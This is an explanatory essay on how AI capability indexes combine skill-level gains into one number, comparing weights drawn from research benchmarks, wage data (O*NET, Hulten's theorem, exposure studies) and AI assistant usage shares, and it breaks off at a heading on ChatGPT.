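# Weighting AI capability gains by economic value or real-world usage

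## How an index turns many skills into one number

An AI capability index is a single number that summarises how well AI systems perform across many kinds of task. Research groups publish these indexes to compare models and track how fast the field is moving. AI systems improve faster at some tasks than at others. Within a year, a model may become far better at writing software but hardly better at calming an angry customer, so its overall improvement depends on how much weight the index gives each skill.

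A skill is a kind of task on which a system can be scored separately, such as debugging code or drafting a contract. A capability gain is the improvement on one skill between two models or two dates. A skill's weight is the share of an index's total that it counts for, and the weights add up to one. Many of the best-known figures for AI progress come from research benchmarks, which are tests that researchers build to be hard to solve but easy to score, such as exam questions, mathematics and coding problems.

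Current models are uneven across skills. *AI software progress*, a page of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on Epoch's general index in September 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Anthropic's models show the same relative strength in software engineering. Epoch also lets readers design their own variant of the index, which involves choosing weights.

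### A common unit for different skills

Averaging gains across skills requires a common unit. A ten-point gain on a mathematics test is not obviously comparable to a ten per cent reduction in error at predicting text. The usual method is to convert both into training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute can serve as the common unit because more of it has fairly reliably produced better models.

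Better methods work like extra compute. If a team finds a way to reach last year's performance with half the operations, its effective compute doubles on the same budget. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* expresses effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms and data. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) uses the same convention, under which a field that halves the compute it needs for a fixed result every year doubles its effective compute every year.

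The compute-equivalent gain applies the idea to one new method and one skill. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures the performance of a model with training compute C, with and without the new method. It then estimates C′, the training compute that a model without the method would need to match the performance with it. The gain is C′/C. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied this measure to OpenAI's o1, an early model that works through a problem at length before it answers. It estimated that GPT-4o, o1's predecessor without that ability, would have needed roughly ten times as much compute to match o1 on two sets of mathematics problems and one of difficult science questions.

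A tenfold increase is a little over three doublings, since 2³ = 8. Doublings are easier to work with because they add, so three doublings followed by another make four.

The figure for o1 holds for those three tests but may not hold for others. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, the clearest example of a gain that varies by test is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that its developers trained further on human demonstrations and ratings. Measured by how often human judges preferred its answers, the gain was above 3,900, or nearly 12 doublings. On three language benchmarks it was above 130, about 7 doublings, and on many others there was little or no gain. Davidson and colleagues point out that the top figure overstates the method's benefit, because the developers were training for human preference. Even so, no single multiplier describes this model. The same is true of Toolformer, a model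 with access to tools including a calculator, a search engine and a translation system. Its gain exceeded 20 on factual knowledge and mathematics, but it made no significant gain in translation.

A statement like "the new model is worth ten times the compute" is incomplete unless it specifies the skill. If a model improved greatly at coding but little at dealing with people, a single figure must give the gain in coding, the gain in dealing with people, or a blend of the two in proportions that somebody chose.

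Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made that choice with little discussion in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a widely known estimate of algorithmic progress. They collected results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 and could use about 231. They began with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters N and its quantity of training data D. They then let the effective values of both inputs grow over time, so that a newer model counts as having more parameters and data than an older one of the same size. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rates of effective N and effective D add up to the growth rate of effective compute. Their median estimate is that effective compute doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months.

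Their formula measures error in predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles and of the Penn Treebank, an old standard collection of English text. As an index, the estimate puts a weight of one on next-word prediction and zero on everything else. It also leaves out whatever developers do after the main training run, such as practice at following instructions, and this omission matters more for some skills than for others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compared models before and after that later training, and found that models fresh from the main run already come close to the attainable score on knowledge tests but fall well short of it on mathematics and instruction following.

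An index built on compute-equivalent gains has the same weaknesses as the gains themselves. Where extra compute barely helps, a modest improvement looks very large because matching it would take a huge amount of compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from careful data cleaning plus majority voting (the model answers many times and submits its most common answer) at 1,200,000 on a hard mathematics test and 6 on an easier one, or about 20 doublings against 2.6. They regard some of these estimates as implausibly high. Even with a weight of only 5 per cent, the hard test would add a doubling to the index. If the older model could not do the task with any amount of compute, no ratio exists, and the new skill drops out of the average unless somebody makes up a number for it.

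The gain also depends on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single multiplier with a function f(C), where the new method needs only C/f(C) compute to match the old method's result at compute C. The paper compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an earlier design. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of performance and 29 times at a more demanding one. The paper concludes that progress can look exponential against one baseline and be zero against another. An index therefore has to use the same baseline and a comparable scale for all its skills. Otherwise, some of the differences between skills will come from differences in baseline or scale.

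### The formula, with invented numbers

With gains in a common unit, the index is a weighted average:

I = Σ wᵢ gᵢ = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃ + …

Here wᵢ is the weight of skill i and gᵢ is the gain on it. Consumer price indices have the same form. Diewert's *Consumer Price Index Theory* (2021) shows that the Laspeyres index, a standard formula, is an average of price ratios weighted by each product's share of spending in the starting period. A jump in the price of bread therefore moves the index in proportion to what people spent on bread in that period. For AI, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a similar weighted average. It measures gains in the logarithm of compute and uses openly subjective weights, which apply to levels of capability instead of skills.

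Suppose two models a year apart used the same training compute, and the newer one gained 3 doublings of effective compute on coding, 1 on document work and 0.5 on dealing with people. These figures and the weights in the table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Skill | Gain (doublings a year) | Research-benchmark weight | Usage weight | Wage weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
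| Document work | 1 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Dealing with people | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| **Index** | | **2.375** | **1.65** | **0.95** |

The research-benchmark column, for instance, is 0.70 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.375 doublings per year. For the same model, the research-benchmark weights give a doubling about every five months, the usage weights about every seven months, and the wage weights a little under every thirteen months.

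The formula also requires choosing a type of average. Diewert lists this among the choices a price statistician must make, along with which items to include and where the weights come from. Averaging the multiples (8, 2 and about 1.4) instead of the doublings would raise the gain implied by the table from 5.2-fold to 6.2-fold for the research-benchmark index and from 1.9-fold to 2.3-fold for the wage index. Averaging doublings gives less influence to a skill that improves much faster than the others. With either method, fast progress on code makes up for slow progress on people skills, which may be a poor description of a job that needs both.

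### Why the answers differ

A simple rule accounts for the gap between any two of these indices. Let aᵢ be one set of weights and bᵢ another. Both indices use the same gains, so

I(a) − I(b) = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) gᵢ.

Now let rᵢ = aᵢ/bᵢ, the ratio of the two weights on skill i. A ratio of 7 means that the skill counts seven times as much under a as under b. Since aᵢ = bᵢrᵢ, the gap becomes

I(a) − I(b) = Σ bᵢ (rᵢ − 1) gᵢ.

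The average of the ratios, taken with the weights b, is Σ bᵢrᵢ = Σ aᵢ = 1. So rᵢ − 1 is the distance of each ratio from its own average, and those distances sum to zero when b weights them. It follows that one can subtract any constant from all the gains without changing the total. Subtracting their average under b, which is I(b), gives

I(a) − I(b) = Σ bᵢ (rᵢ − 1)(gᵢ − I(b)).

The right-hand side is a covariance, a measure of whether two quantities tend to lie above their averages together. In words, the difference between two indices is the covariance, under the second set of weights, between the ratio of the weights and the gains. (The second set must give every skill some weight, or the ratio does not exist. Where it gives none, the plain difference in the first line still works.)

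Here is the check for research-benchmark weights against wage weights, where I(b) = 0.95:

| Skill | Wage weight | Ratio of weights | Ratio − 1 | Gain − 0.95 | Product with wage weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.10 | 7 | 6 | 2.05 | 1.2300 |
| Document work | 0.40 | 0.625 | −0.375 | 0.05 | −0.0075 |
| Dealing with people | 0.50 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.45 | 0.2025 |
| **Sum** | | | | | **1.425** |

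Subtracting 0.95 from 2.375 directly also gives 1.425. Most of this gap comes from coding, which gets seven times the weight and improves fastest by far. Dealing with people also widens the gap, because it loses weight and improves slowly.

*Von Bortkiewicz Formulae* (Stuvel, 1989) credits the result to the statistician Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz, who in 1923 linked the gap between two standard price indices to the way prices and quantities move together. One index weights price changes by what people bought at the start of the period, the other by what they bought at the end. In Diewert's derivation, the gap is the covariance of price ratios with quantity ratios, divided by an index of quantities, which converts the quantity ratios into ratios of weights. The covariance is usually negative for consumers, who buy less of what has become more expensive. *Covariances and relationships between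 price indices* (von der Lippe, 2012) extends the theorem to other pairs of indices. For AI, the covariance could well be positive. If people hand over more of the tasks at which models have just improved, weighting by end-of-year usage will give a faster pace of improvement than weighting by start-of-year usage.

Weights change the measured pace only when the skills given more weight improve at a different speed from the rest. If all three skills in the example had gained 2 doublings, every set of weights would have given 2. Large changes in the weights can also cancel out. Weights of 15 per cent on coding, 15 on documents and 70 on people give an index of 0.95, the same as the wage weights of 10, 40 and 50. The 25 points taken from document work, which gained 1 doubling, are split between coding and people in a mix whose average gain is also 1. In price statistics, the choice of formula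 normally matters because prices and quantities are far from moving in proportion across goods, according to the IMF's guidance for compilers of producer price indices.

There is good reason to doubt that the choice of weights matters much for AI. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated, even across subjects that seem unrelated, and that this is why Epoch can merge them into one index. It leaves open whether this is because developers work on every subject at once or because the scores reflect some general ability. *Prescriptive Scaling* lends some support to the second explanation, since only one of the underlying dimensions it extracts from benchmark scores rises steadily with the compute of the main training run.

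But two skills can have correlated scores and still improve at different rates. If coding gained 3 doublings a year and dealing with people gained 0.5, both would rise in straight lines and correlate perfectly, but the two indices in the check above would still differ by a factor of 2.5. The correlation is also known only for skills that have been tested. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) finds that benchmarks for AI agents largely omit interpersonal skills, which most jobs require.

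There is some reason to expect research-benchmark weights to have a positive covariance with gains. Wang and colleagues think that benchmark builders favour work with clear instructions and easily checked results because it is convenient. Developers can also train models more easily on such work. The same skills would then get both extra weight and faster improvement, and research benchmarks would overstate the pace of progress on everything else. Epoch AI raises a similar worry about estimates of efficiency gains, that the field may be getting much better mainly at what it can easily measure. Its author guesses that this warrants only slightly more scepticism, since models do carry some of their improvement over to other tasks, but says he cannot be more precise.

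### Where the weights come from

Every research benchmark weights its subjects, if only by the number of questions it includes on each. An author who wants weights with some outside justification can draw mainly on task-value benchmarks, usage shares or wages. A task-value benchmark is a test made of work that people are paid for, with a price or wage cost attached to each task. A usage share is the fraction of conversations, users or tokens (the word fragments in which AI services count text) that falls on a given task. The economist Francis Edgeworth, whom Diewert quotes, held in 1888 that there are "as many kinds of average as there are purposes", and each of these sources suits a different purpose.

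Wage-based weights combine O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks, skills and activities in each occupation, with each occupation's wage bill. The wage bill is employment multiplied by pay, so an occupation with 100,000 workers on $50,000 a year has a wage bill of $5 billion. To weight a skill, Wang and colleagues multiply each occupation's wage bill by O\*NET's rating of how important the skill is in that occupation, then add up the results across occupations.

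## Weights taken from wages

Wage weights count an improvement in AI more heavily when employers spend more on the work it affects. To calculate them, an analyst lists the tasks in each occupation, divides the occupation's pay among them, and adds up the results across the economy. The US government publishes good data for the first and last steps, but dividing pay among tasks involves a lot of guesswork.

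### Dividing up an occupation's pay

Paralegals, who do research and prepare documents for lawyers, make a convenient example. O\*NET's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* lists 14 tasks for them. Five are document and research work, such as drafting briefs and summarising records. Four mostly involve dealing with people, such as meeting clients or arbitrating disputes. The other five are practical support, including filing pleadings, organising exhibits and managing attorneys' calendars. (O\*NET does not sort the tasks this way; the grouping only keeps the example short.)

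Wagedex's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants Salary*, which republishes official data, lists 392,880 paralegal jobs in May 2025, with mean pay of $69,700. Multiplying the two gives a wage bill of about $27.4 billion. Median pay, $62,890, would give $24.7 billion, a tenth less, because high earners pull the mean up. Only the mean gives the true total, but the mean and median are easy to confuse. O\*NET's *National Wages 23-2011.00* gives $62,890 as what paralegals earn "on average", although the table on the same page lists it as the median. Wang and colleagues use median pay in their weights, which understates the wage bill of any occupation with a long tail of high earners.

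The table splits the $27.4 billion among the tasks in three ways. The total is real, but the ratings and hours behind the last two columns are invented.

| Task group | Equal split | By importance rating | By working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and research (5 tasks) | $9.8bn (36%) | $12.0bn (44%) | $17.8bn (65%) |
| Dealing with people (4 tasks) | $7.8bn (29%) | $6.6bn (24%) | $2.7bn (10%) |
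| Practical support (5 tasks) | $9.8bn (36%) | $8.8bn (32%) | $6.8bn (25%) |

The importance column assumes average ratings of 4.4, 3.0 and 3.2 out of 5 for the three groups. The hours column assumes a 40-hour week with 26 hours on documents, 4 on people and 10 on support. The weight of document work nearly doubles from the first column to the last.

Importance ratings compress the differences between tasks. On a scale from 1 to 5, the top task can count for at most five times as much as the bottom one, even if it takes fifty times as many hours. Hours would be a better basis for splitting pay, since most employers pay for time, but the survey data do not include them. O\*NET's *Task Ratings* file gives the importance, relevance and frequency of each task, with error bounds and a flag for imprecise estimates. To convert frequency to hours, an analyst has to guess how long each task takes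 each time. The ratings also vary in age because O\*NET updates them in batches. Its 25.0 release, for example, updated 100 occupations using data from workers in those jobs and from occupational experts. O\*NET has task ratings for only 894 of the occupations it lists.

The last step is to add up across occupations. Suppose Wₒ is the wage bill of occupation o, rₒₛ is its rating for skill s, and Rₒ is the sum of all its ratings. The weight of skill s is then

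wₛ = Σₒ Wₒ (rₒₛ / Rₒ) ÷ Σₒ Wₒ.

Dividing by Rₒ makes the pieces of each occupation add up to its payroll. Wang and colleagues print their formula without this division, so an occupation whose workers rate everything as important gets more weight than its payroll warrants. They caution that their figures approximate the relative importance of each skill and do not count the workers who use it.

The denominator is the US labour market, which *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) puts at $9.4 trillion. Under the importance split, paralegals' document work is about 0.13 per cent of that. Adding the shares for the same work by lawyers, insurance clerks and others would give the weight of document work in the wage-weighted index.

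### From pay to exposure

A wage bill measures what employers pay for work, whether or not AI can do any of it. Many researchers therefore combine it with exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up substantially under a stated rule. Wang and colleagues used a loose version of this method, in which a language model labelled each task as digital or physical. They then multiplied each occupation's pay by its digital share, which was 88 per cent for management and 70 per cent for legal work.

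A much stricter and widely cited rule comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. The study labels 19,265 O\*NET tasks and 2,087 broader work activities. A task is labelled E1 if a chatbot like ChatGPT could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality, E2 if that would require extra software built on top of the model, and E0 if neither would do it. Eloundou and colleagues describe the 50 per cent threshold as somewhat arbitrary and say they chose it partly because annotators could easily interpret it.

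Three measures combine the labels. The measure α counts only E1 tasks, β adds E2 tasks at half weight because they need additional investment, and ζ adds them at full weight. Human raters found that the average occupation had 14 per cent of its tasks exposed under α, 30 per cent under β and 46 per cent under ζ. GPT-4, applying nearly the same rules, found 14, 34 and 55 per cent.

Suppose that paralegals' document tasks are E1, their support tasks E2 and their tasks with people E0 (these labels are also invented). Under the importance split, exposure is 44 per cent on α, 60 per cent on β and 76 per cent on ζ, or $12.0 billion, $16.4 billion and $20.8 billion of pay. If the split varies as well, the range widens to between $9.8 billion (equal split, α) and $24.6 billion (hours split, ζ). To get the exposed share of the economy, an analyst multiplies each occupation's exposure by its wage bill,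 adds up the products and divides by total pay.

Eloundou and colleagues mostly count workers instead of dollars. They estimate that about 80 per cent of US workers are in occupations with at least 10 per cent of tasks exposed under β, and 19 per cent are in occupations with at least half of tasks exposed. Weighting by pay would probably raise the overall exposed share, because higher-paid occupations tend to be more exposed in their data. The rule from the previous section applies, with relative pay in place of the ratio of weights.

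An exposure share is a weighted average in which each task's gain can only be 0, ½ or 1. Once a chatbot can halve the time a task takes, later improvements at that task leave the figure unchanged, even if the model later does the whole task alone. Exposure is therefore a reasonable measure of how much paid work AI can affect, but a poor measure of how fast AI is improving. The labels also reflect the technology of early 2023, when the annotators had GPT-3.5 models as their reference point.

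Eloundou and colleagues ran one set of analyses with O\*NET's importance scores and found no significant changes, which suggests that the arbitrary splitting of jobs into tasks may not matter much on average. But errors can cancel in an average over a thousand occupations and still be large for any one of them. Without importance weights, for example, barbers come out as reasonably highly exposed, presumably because keeping the books counts for as much as cutting hair.

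The labels are a bigger source of error. Under β, the human and GPT-4 labels matched only about two-thirds of the time. The annotators mostly did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" applies both to casino cashiers, who hand over money in person, and to online merchants, who do everything on a computer. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis would be largely invalid if dividing jobs into tasks misrepresents how people work.

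Chopra and colleagues base their index on existing AI tools rather than on judgments about potential time savings. They catalogued more than 13,000 tools from software directories and the automation platform Zapier. A language model inferred from each tool's description which skills the tool can perform, and people reviewed the results. A skill counts as automatable if a tool exists that a language model can use for the relevant tasks. An occupation's index weights each skill by its importance, automatability and prevalence, and ranges from 0 to 100 per cent. The paper describes this weighting in words but gives no formula. Chopra and colleagues then use median pay and employment to convert the index into dollars.

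They find that AI's overlap with computing and technology jobs, where adoption is most visible, is worth 2.2 per cent of US wage value, or about $211 billion. Across administrative, financial and professional work, they put the figure at 11.7 per cent, or about $1.2 trillion. However, 11.7 per cent of the $9.4 trillion in total US wages is $1.1 trillion, possibly because the percentage is an average of the states' values and not a share of national pay.

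The evidence behind the larger figure is thin. Chopra and colleagues compared their technology index with data on where people use Anthropic's Claude. When they sorted the states into three tiers, 69 per cent landed in the same tier on both measures, against the third or so expected by chance. But that test covers only the 2.2 per cent. A second test found that workers often move between occupations with similar skill profiles, which supports the profiles but is weak evidence of what the tools can do. Chopra and colleagues call the index a measure of maximum exposure, because it assumes that a skill a tool shows in one occupation carries over to others. Elsewhere they call it conservative, because it leaves out models not yet packaged into products. It is hard to know which error is larger.

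Two groups using O\*NET tasks and official US employment data estimate exposure at anywhere from about 12 to 46 per cent. Part of that gap comes from weighting, since Chopra and colleagues weight by pay while the averages from Eloundou and colleagues count every occupation equally. Most of it probably comes from the rule for what counts as exposed.

### Hulten's theorem

The best argument for weighting by wages comes from a result in economics known as Hulten's theorem. For small improvements, the productivity gain for the whole economy equals the sum of each task's share of total cost times the fraction by which its cost falls:

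productivity gain ≈ Σ sᵢ cᵢ

Here sᵢ is task i's share of costs and cᵢ is the saving on that task. Productivity means total factor productivity, or output per unit of all inputs combined.

For example, suppose a firm spends $100 to make its product, including $10 on drafting documents. If drafting becomes 5 per cent cheaper and the firm changes nothing else, it saves 50 cents, or 0.5 per cent of its costs. It might save a little more by using more drafting and less of something else, but it had already chosen the cheapest mix it could find, so for a small change in price this extra saving is close to zero. In symbols, ∂ln C/∂ln pᵢ = sᵢ, where C is the cost of a unit of output, pᵢ is the price of task i and sᵢ is that task's share of costs. For a small change in price, the percentage change in the firm's costs depends only on this share, not on how its tasks fit together.

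Cost shares are a principled choice of weights because a 5 per cent saving is worth twice as much on a task with twice the cost share. OpenAI drew on a similar idea when it used total pay to choose the occupations for GDPval, its benchmark of professional work.

However, the theorem is about cost savings, and an AI capability index measures something else, such as the doublings of effective compute in the previous section. Three doublings on coding might cut the cost of coding by 60 per cent, or not at all if the model still makes too many mistakes to be relied on. A wage-weighted average of capability gains uses the theorem's weights, but it can't be treated as an estimate of productivity gains unless somebody also works out how much the capability gains reduce costs.

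The economist Daron Acemoglu avoids this problem by using savings directly. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, takes existing estimates of exposure and of productivity improvements on individual tasks and puts them through a version of Hulten's theorem. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, breaks the calculation into four inputs:

productivity gain ≈ task scope × feasibility × labour share × gain per task

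Task scope is the share of tasks AI can do, weighted by the wage bill. Acemoglu puts it at about 20 per cent. Feasibility is the share of those tasks for which AI is worth its cost, and he takes 23 per cent from research on computer vision. Wages are only part of what a task costs, and labour's share is about 57 per cent. The gain per task is a 27 per cent saving in labour costs, based on experiments with writers and customer-support staff. The product is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.57 × 0.27 ≈ 0.0071.

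That is a gain of 0.71 per cent over ten years in the April 2024 draft, and 0.66 per cent in the published version. The draft then reduces its figure to less than 0.55 per cent, on the grounds that the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn, while later gains would have to come from tasks where success depends on context and there is no objective measure to learn from. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on an economics blog, points out that 0.71 per cent over ten years is only about 0.07 per cent a year. The post treats 0.71 percentage points as plausible, apparently as an annual rate, which would be ten times as much.

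Disagreement about this estimate is mostly about the inputs, which are multiplied together, so the effect of changing each one is easy to see. If AI were worth its cost for every exposed task, rather than 23 per cent of them, the ten-year gain would be 3.1 per cent. If it also halved labour costs on those tasks, the gain would be 5.7 per cent. Raising the task scope to 46 per cent, the ζ figure for the average occupation, would then bring the gain to 13 per cent, or about 1.2 per cent a year. The blog's 0.71 points a year, about 7 per cent over a decade, falls between the last two estimates.

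The wage weights affect only the first input. Changing the exposure rule from α to ζ can roughly triple the result, but changing feasibility alone can more than quadruple it. Feasibility is also the input most likely to change as AI gets cheaper and more reliable.

### When a task becomes very cheap

Hulten's theorem holds for small changes, but many of the changes that interest people in AI are large. In the paralegal example, suppose that each case needs documents, dealings with people and practical support in fixed proportions, so that extra drafting cannot replace a meeting. Document work starts at 44 per cent of the cost. The table compares the gain predicted from fixed weights with the actual change in cases handled per dollar.

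| Speed at document work | Gain predicted by fixed weights | Actual gain | Documents' share of cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.04 times | 1.04 times | 42% |
| 2 times | 1.36 times | 1.28 times | 28% |
| 8 times | 2.50 times | 1.63 times | 9% |
| 1,024 times | 21 times | 1.78 times | 0.1% |

The rule works very well for the 10 per cent improvement but is wrong by a factor of 12 for the thousandfold improvement. Even if documents cost nothing, the other tasks would still cost 56 per cent of what the case used to cost, so the gain can never exceed 1/0.56, or about 1.79 times. As document work speeds up, its share of the cost shrinks and each further doubling is worth less than the one before, but an index with fixed weights gives every doubling the same credit.

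The tasks need not fit together this rigidly. Economists describe how easily a firm can replace one task with another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. With g as the improvement in logarithms and s as the starting cost share, the gain is approximately

s g + ½ (σ − 1) s (1 − s) g².

The first term is Hulten's rule. The second is negligible when g is small but grows with the square of g. If σ is below 1, the firm cannot easily substitute towards the cheaper task, so that task's cost share falls and Hulten's rule overstates the gain. If σ is above 1, the firm shifts work towards the cheaper task, so its cost share rises and the rule understates the gain. If σ is exactly 1, the shares stay constant and the fixed weights are right. Anyone who uses fixed wage weights for large improvements is therefore assuming that σ equals 1, usually without saying so.

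Which case applies varies with the work and has to be determined empirically. Eloundou and colleagues note that some tasks must come before others, which suggests that substitution is often hard. But clients might ask for many more contract reviews if each one cost only a few dollars. The choice barely affects Acemoglu's estimate because his inputs are small. Even with the rigid version, the second term reduces the estimate by less than a tenth.

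The usual remedy for an index of AI progress is to update the weights each year. The invented wage weights from the previous section gave an index of 0.95 doublings for the first year. If each doubling halves the cost of a task and the tasks are needed in fixed proportions, coding falls from 10 to 2 per cent of costs after that year and dealing with people rises from 50 to 62 per cent. With these new weights, the same gains in the second year give an index of only 0.73 doublings. Measured progress slows even though every skill is improving as fast as before, because the weight has moved to the skill that improves slowest.

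The data for updating these weights are weakest at the task level, where they matter most. Official pay and employment figures come out every year, but they cover whole occupations. In an earlier release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 354,890 paralegals with mean pay of $66,460, a wage bill of $23.6 billion, compared with $27.4 billion in May 2025. If AI took over most drafting and paralegals spent the time with clients instead, the wage bill might not change at all. The shift would appear only in the task ratings, which O\*NET updates much less often.

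### Taking wages as a measure of output

Using wages as weights also assumes that pay reflects what the work is worth. In a competitive market, employers hire until the last hour of work adds about as much as it costs. The wage therefore measures the value of one more hour, which can be far below the average value of the work if many people can do it. Pay also depends on bargaining power and on rules about who may practise a profession. Legal occupations had median pay of $102,500 in May 2025, against $50,980 for all occupations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A wage-weighted index would count an hour of legal work that AI becomes able to do about twice as much as an hour in the typical job. Some of that difference surely reflects skill, but some comes from licensing, and wage data don't show how much is due to each.

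Pay also varies widely within occupations. In 2025, the lowest-paid tenth of paralegals earned $44,740 or less, and the highest-paid tenth earned $101,500 or more. If senior paralegals spend more of their time with clients, an hour with clients costs more than an hour of filing, and weights based on working hours would undervalue client work even if the hours were recorded perfectly. The official figures that Eloundou and colleagues use mostly leave out self-employed and undocumented workers, and unpaid work gets no weight.

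The most serious objection concerns research and development. Hulten's theorem measures how much more efficiently an economy can do the things it already does. Better research can also speed up later improvements everywhere, and the research payroll does not reflect this. *contra acemoglu on ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's overall economic effects but leaves out the most important channels. It suggests that just making research more capital-intensive, as more fields adopt methods that use a lot of computing power, could double productivity growth.

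That figure is speculative, but an invented example shows that the omission could matter. Suppose research is 2 per cent of all costs and AI makes it 25 per cent cheaper. Hulten's rule gives a one-off gain of 0.5 per cent. If the same change also raised annual productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points, the extra growth would match that gain within five years and keep accumulating. An index that captured this would have to give AI's research skills far more weight than researchers' wages imply, and wage data can't be used to estimate how much more.

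## Weights taken from how people use AI assistants

Wages show what employers pay for a task, but not whether people use AI for it. Companies that run AI assistants have the conversations, so they can weight each task by how often it comes up. If 20 per cent of conversations involve fixing software, then fixing software gets a weight of 0.2. Usage data also cover unpaid tasks, such as homework and holiday planning. To turn private conversations into published weights, someone has to decide which conversations to sample, how to sort them and what to count.

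### From private conversations to usage shares

The most detailed public figures come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. The January report, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), explains the method at length. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) followed in March, and another report came out in June. The June report appears to be the latest, since Anthropic last updated the index's online dashboard on 26 June 2026.

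For the January report, Anthropic randomly sampled 1 million conversations from Claude.ai, its consumer service, and 1 million records from its API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. Both samples cover 13 to 20 November 2025. Each API record is one prompt and one response rather than a whole conversation, because the data doesn't link a request to earlier ones.

Anthropic then has Claude label each transcript in the sample by answering questions about it, such as whether the user wanted help with work, coursework or something personal. A separate step matches conversations to tasks in O\*NET. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's original procedure as a tree search. Anthropic grouped the tasks under broader headings, and the model works down from the broadest heading to a single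 task, so it doesn't have to choose among about 19,000 tasks at once.

To protect privacy, Anthropic discards any category with fewer than 15 conversations or 5 accounts. It also groups similar requests into clusters without using O\*NET, and each cluster needs at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts. These limits hardly affect the weights of common tasks, but a skill that few people have tried yet can disappear from the data.

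Cut-offs matter much more when an analyst combines usage with pay. Anthropic used Hulten's theorem to estimate how much Claude could add to US productivity growth. Counting only tasks with at least 200 conversations in the sample of one million gave 1.8 percentage points a year over a decade, while counting every task with at least 15 gave roughly 5. The calculation weights each task by its share of pay, however rarely it appears in the sample, so 15 conversations are enough for a task to count as faster across the whole economy. Anthropic chose the higher cut-off because it reproduced the result of an earlier, smaller sample.

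The labels are approximate. Anthropic tested its newer classifiers against a human researcher on a small set of Claude.ai transcripts that users had submitted with feedback, and tested the API versions on internal and synthetic data. It describes the measures as directionally accurate but not exact. It also switched the classifying model from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 between the August and November samples. Anthropic had found that such changes usually have modest effects, but a difference of a point or so between those samples could still come from the switch.

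### How the shares have moved

More than 3,000 O\*NET tasks appeared in Claude.ai conversations in November 2025, but the ten most common made up 24 per cent of conversations. Correcting software errors alone accounted for 6 per cent. By February 2026, the share of the ten most common tasks had fallen to 19 per cent, according to Anthropic's March report.

Claude.ai users had started doing a wider range of tasks, but they had also moved some of their coding elsewhere. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends its traffic through the API and splits work into many small calls, each with its own task label. Coding therefore makes up a smaller share of Claude.ai use, and on the API it is spread over many categories. The ten most common API tasks had a 33 per cent share in February, almost the same as in November. An index based only on Claude.ai would have shown a decline in coding that was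 partly due to users switching products.

The mix of purposes also changed. Between November and February, coursework fell from 19 to 12 per cent of Claude.ai conversations and personal use rose from 35 to 42 per cent, while work stayed at 46 per cent. Anthropic attributes some of the fall in coursework to winter holidays and some of the rise in personal use to new, more casual users. These shifts are not evidence of what the models could do.

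Over the same three months, the average US wage for the tasks on Claude.ai fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour. Part of the drop came from coding moving to the API, and the rest came mainly from simple questions about things like sports results and the weather. O\*NET describes only paid work, so a question about home maintenance is assigned the wage of someone who does it for a living. An analyst who wants weights for professional skills would do better to exclude personal conversations first.

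Anthropic's earlier reports each used a single week of data. For the June report, Anthropic sampled continuously and found that personal use made up about 35 per cent of weekday conversations and just under 50 per cent of weekend ones. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A one-week sample taken at the wrong time would badly distort the weight of tax work, but averaging over a year would solve this.

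Computing gets the largest usage weight at every date. In the June report, computer and mathematical occupations had about 30 per cent of Claude usage but only 4 per cent of US jobs, so the ratio of their usage weight to their employment weight is about 7.5. The ratio of usage weight to wage weight would be lower because computing jobs pay well, but still far above 1.

Computing's share of use depends on the classification scheme. Anthropic's January report puts it at 34 per cent of Claude.ai use in November in one chapter and 36 per cent in another. When Anthropic sorted June conversations by what Claude produced, code and technical work came to only about a sixth. That figure includes Cowork, a product for longer-running tasks, and leaves out Claude Code, so it isn't directly comparable. But the change in method probably explains some of the gap, because a conversation in which Claude explains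 how a program works counts as computing when sorted by task but as an explanation when sorted by output.

### ChatGPT and the public conversations

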